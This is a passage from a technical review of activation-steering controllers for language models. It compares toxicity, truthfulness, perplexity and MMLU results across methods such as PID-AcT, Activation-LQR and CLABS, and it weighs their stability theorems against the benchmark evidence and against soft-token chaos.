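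PID-AcT, the version tested here, adds integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT, an existing method that steers with the difference in means, so comparing the two shows what those terms contribute. According to the classifier, they lowered toxicity from 0.68% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.21% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B, or by about two and five texts per 1,000. The Gemma gain is slightly smaller than the reported spread between runs for that model (0.21 points), and the Llama gain is about equal to the spread for Llama.

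### A comparison by a competitor

Skifstad and colleagues compared all the main methods on RealToxicityPrompts, using five runs of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the toxicity rate, with perplexity in brackets:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16% (8.95) | 5.14% (6.74) | 3.26% (8.30) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% (8.70) | 0.72% (7.92) | 3.64% (10.03) |
| PID-AcT | 0.86% (8.20) | 0.70% (7.59) | 3.52% (8.99) |
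| ODESteer | 0.58% (11.62) | 0.70% (8.72) | 0.68% (10.82) |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.80% (11.68) | 0.66% (8.10) | 0.60% (8.17) |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18% (12.26) | 0.12% (8.35) | 0.12% (9.01) |

Here the integral and derivative terms did not help. PID-AcT was worse than Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B, the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues reported. The two methods were equal on Llama-3-8B, and neither reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. The difference on Gemma is again no larger than the spread between runs, so it is unclear from the two papers whether these terms reduce toxicity.

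Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity in all three models, but on Gemma-2-2B it also had the highest perplexity, 37% above the unsteered model's. Its toxicity rates correspond to six to nine texts out of 5,000, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The paper describes the reductions as about 30-fold to over 50-fold, but in its main table they range from 17- to 43-fold across four models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, toxicity fell only fivefold, from 5.64% to 1.12%. In Qwen-2.5-3B, toxicity fell to 0.12% but perplexity rose from 8.96 to 22.35, and the paper has no explanation for this increase.

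The team that developed Activation-LQR ran this comparison and chose the settings for the competing methods. It says it tuned every method on its main score and on the diversity of its text. Such choices can matter more than the method. For example, ordinary activation addition left Llama-3-8B at 5.57% toxicity in the test by Nguyen and colleagues but at 0.56% in this one. Here it also cut MMLU accuracy from 66% to 48%, which suggests that the model was steered much more strongly. A team with no method of its own would have less reason to tune one method more carefully than another.

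The evidence that the toxicity direction works on other prompts is better. Using directions built from RealToxicityPrompts, Skifstad and colleagues steered six models on prompts from the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. Toxicity fell from 7.18% to 0.24% in Llama-3-8B and from 3.44% to zero in Gemma-2-9B. The directions are therefore not specific to one dataset, although both datasets concern toxic English text.

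Low toxicity can also mean that the text has broken down. In the earlier example, Setpoint-PID on Qwen-2.5-3B had a toxicity of only 0.66% but a perplexity of 376. The diversity score, which is the share of distinct word pairs, detects repetitive text but not this kind of failure. It improved from 67% to 84% because nearly random words seldom repeat.

Comparing two controllers at the same λ can also mislead, since one may steer more strongly. On highly toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more than Activation-LQR at low λ but ruined most models' text at high λ. Comparing settings that leave similar toxicity is fairer. The better controller then depends on the model, at least when judged by toxicity and the share of distinct word pairs. In Gemma-2-9B, Setpoint-PID at λ = 1 did better, with 1.0% toxicity and 63% distinct word pairs, compared with 1.5% and 56% for Activation-LQR at λ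 = 2.5. In Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR at λ = 2.5 did better, with 1.3% and 55%, compared with 2.7% and 54% for Setpoint-PID at λ = 1.

### Truthfulness and general knowledge

The truthfulness tests use TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. In Llama-3.2-1B, activation addition raised the share of truthful answers from 42% to 62% but cut the share of informative ones from 95% to 54%, so the combined score fell from 40 to 33.

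In the comparison by Skifstad and colleagues, Activation-LQR raised the combined score in all seven models tested. Its largest gains came with larger Qwen models, which also lost the most accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | TruthfulQA score, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
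| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

Steering made the two Qwen models more truthful on TruthfulQA but about seven points less accurate on MMLU, an exam about facts. These losses are too large to be noise. The direction may represent caution about popular beliefs more than truth in general. Such caution would help on questions about misconceptions but could hurt on an exam where the obvious answer is often correct. Strong steering may also simply disrupt the model. In Qwen-2.5-14B, however, ODESteer reached a TruthfulQA score of 71.6 and lost less than one point on MMLU.

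The gains may also be overstated. The steering vectors came from true and false answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the test used the open-ended version, which contains the same questions. The vectors may therefore partly reflect the test's own answers. All the methods that use contrasting examples had this advantage, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

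PID-AcT again had no effect on Qwen-2.5-14B, with a score of 53.3 compared with 53.2 for the unsteered model.

### What a score can show about a theorem

The theorems about PID Steering and Activation-LQR bound the tracking error, which is the distance between an activation and its target. The benchmark tables do not include this error, so they can't show why PID-AcT left the toxicity of Qwen-2.5-14B unchanged. The activations may have missed their target, which would suggest that the theorem's conditions did not hold. Or they may have reached it without changing the text, which would not contradict the theorem but would show that the target was the wrong one.

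A good score is just as hard to interpret, because low toxicity alone doesn't show that the activations followed their targets. Activation addition cut toxicity in Qwen-2.5-14B to 0.16%, nearly as low as Activation-LQR did, without feedback or a stability theorem. It also lowered MMLU accuracy from 79% to 61%, so Activation-LQR was clearly preferable in practice.

One could distinguish these possibilities by recording the tracking error and the generated text for the same prompts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prompts have a small error. If nearly all the toxic texts come from the other 100, better tracking should help, and a theorem guaranteeing better tracking would be valuable. If the toxic texts are spread evenly over all 1,000, reducing the error would probably make little difference.

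Benchmarks also cannot replace a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker can search for prompts unlike those in the sample.

### Deciding which tokens to steer

Guarantees across layers cover only one forward pass, after which the model samples a token. Later tokens can attend to the steered activations of earlier ones. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that their framework could treat the random sampling as a disturbance, but this disturbance need not be small, since a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Small risks also accumulate over many tokens. If each token has an independent 1% chance of leaving the safe region, a text of 100 tokens stays inside only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if the chance is 0.1%.

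In November 2026, Eshraghi and colleagues introduced a controller that works from token to token, called Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS). The steering vector and its strength are fixed, and the controller decides only whether to add the vector at each token. It measures how well the current activation aligns with the wanted direction, in standard deviations above or below its typical value. The error eₜ is the setpoint of 0.75 minus this alignment. CLABS then steers with probability

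pₜ = p₀ + κ_p eₜ + κ_i ēₜ,

cut off at 0 and 1. Here ēₜ is a running average of the error over roughly the last five tokens, and κ_p and κ_i are the gains. The team adjusts p₀ so that the method steers a chosen share of all tokens.

The stability proof assumes that the alignment s follows

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)s₀ + g mₜ + noise,

where s₀ is the usual alignment without steering, φ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next token, and mₜ is 1 if the controller steers at token t and 0 otherwise. Steering one token therefore always raises the next alignment by g. With the gains used in the experiments (κ_p = 1 and κ_i = 0.2), the proof's condition reduces to g ≤ φ. If half of a deviation carries over, for example, steering one token may raise the alignment by at most half a standard deviation.

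Under this condition, the average error converges to a fixed value and its variance stays bounded. The fixed value is usually nonzero because the running average discounts old errors. With φ = g = 0.5, s₀ = 0 and p₀ = 0.2, the alignment settles at 0.5 instead of 0.75.

Eshraghi and colleagues say that the result applies to the linear model, not to the full process of generating text. The proof also assumes that the cut-offs at 0 and 1 never take effect, which is unlikely with these gains. Since κ_p is 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment can move the probability from 0 to 1. If the alignment follows a bell curve with its usual spread, the probability falls between the cut-offs for at most about 38% of tokens.

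The linear model also cannot explain why CLABS works better than steering at random. It uses the same g for every token, so the average alignment, s₀ + gp/(1 − φ), depends on the share of steered tokens, p, but not on which tokens the controller chooses. As Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge, the choice matters only if steering affects some tokens more than others.

The experimental evidence for choosing tokens carefully is stronger. The experiments reduced toxicity and induced fear or sadness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When steering was limited to a few tokens, CLABS changed a classifier's score two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random did. In the emotion tests, steering about half of the tokens achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them.

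Steering fewer tokens also protected the quality of the text. With the toxicity vector, Gemma-2-2B answered ordinary instructions, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each steered answer was better than the unsteered one:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, lowest current alignment | 24.5 | 57.1% |
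| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

The fourth row shows a simpler method, from the same paper, that keeps no memory of earlier tokens. It did about as well as CLABS in this test, so most of the benefit came from measuring the current alignment. Memory helped more when the controller could steer only a few tokens.

### Stability of an added state

*Thinking in Flow* (ICML 2026) instead gives the model an extra "thought state" that persists while it generates text. A small neural ODE governs this state, and the method adds its output to the residual stream. Separate gates control when the method intervenes and in which direction. The paper reports that Llama and Qwen models resisted distracting text better, with equal or better accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

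The added equation is dissipative, so its state ends up in a bounded region wherever it starts. It is also incrementally stable, so two copies of the state converge if they receive the same input. These properties keep the interventions bounded however long the text becomes. As with ODESteer, the designers supply the differential equation themselves, so continuous-time theory applies to it directly.

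But a bounded intervention can have a large effect on the text. Suppose the model gives two opposite answers probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. A tiny intervention can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may depend on which answer the model outputs. The thought states with and without the intervention would then receive different inputs, so incremental stability would no longer guarantee that they converge.

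### Chaos when the output feeds back

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies feedback without random draws by feeding models a "soft token" at each step. A soft token is the average of the input vectors for every token in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Each soft token replaces the previous one after a fixed prompt, so the state keeps a fixed size. The loop is a discrete-time system whose steps are forward passes rather than layers.

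In models that use the same vectors for input and output, the derivative of one step is

(1/T) × Σ × J.

T is the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. Σ is the covariance of the token vectors under the next-token probabilities, and J is the Jacobian of the whole network. Σ is large when several tokens with very different vectors are likely, and a small change can then shift the average token vector a long way.

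Jones proves that the loop contracts if the temperature T exceeds D²L/4, where D is the largest distance between two token vectors and L is the largest norm of J over all possible states. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this condition requires a temperature of at least 2,700 at every steering strength he sampled, and at least 56,000 at one of them. In four long tests without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. Like the Lipschitz bounds for layers, this bound is correct but far too conservative for practical use.

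Within the usual range of temperatures, small changes in steering can switch the loop between repeating text and chaos, in which tiny differences grow and the text never settles into a cycle. In one detailed map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 30% of the combinations of temperature and steering strength looked chaotic over 300 steps. In a sample of these, about three quarters stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. The steering vectors were only 6–8% as long as a typical residual-stream vector. Random vectors also produced chaos, so it does not require a meaningful direction. In most of the models tested, temperature alone produced it too.

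Jones combined parts of the steered and unsteered models along the same recorded paths to find where steering adds instability. Steering only the readout, where the network's final state becomes a soft token, increased the logarithmic growth of small differences by 0.81 per step, while steering only the network reduced it by 0.49. A controller that makes the layers less sensitive could therefore make this loop less stable, because tokens compete after the last layer.

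The study's strongest guarantees concern repeating text. Using interval arithmetic, which accounts for every possible rounding error, Jones proved that the complete steered transformer has a cycle of eight soft tokens that attracts nearby states. The most probable tokens in that cycle read ". This is there is a is a", which is not text anyone would want. The proof needs no continuous-time approximation of the layers, but it covers only one setting and starting points close to the cycle.

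These results matter most for reasoning methods that feed soft tokens back into the model. With one such method, Soft Thinking, changing only how requests were grouped on the processor changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school mathematics problems. With ordinary step-by-step answering, in which the model always picks the most probable token, 2.3% of answers changed. But the model solved only 22–30% of the problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 89% with ordinary answering, so part of the instability may reflect poor performance.

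Jones points out that ordinary generation is a different system because the model picks actual tokens and the context grows. He also tested whether chaos in the soft-token loop predicts worse answers in ordinary generation. Slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour for 508 of 1,000 multiplication prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher when the loop was chaotic (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 1.08).
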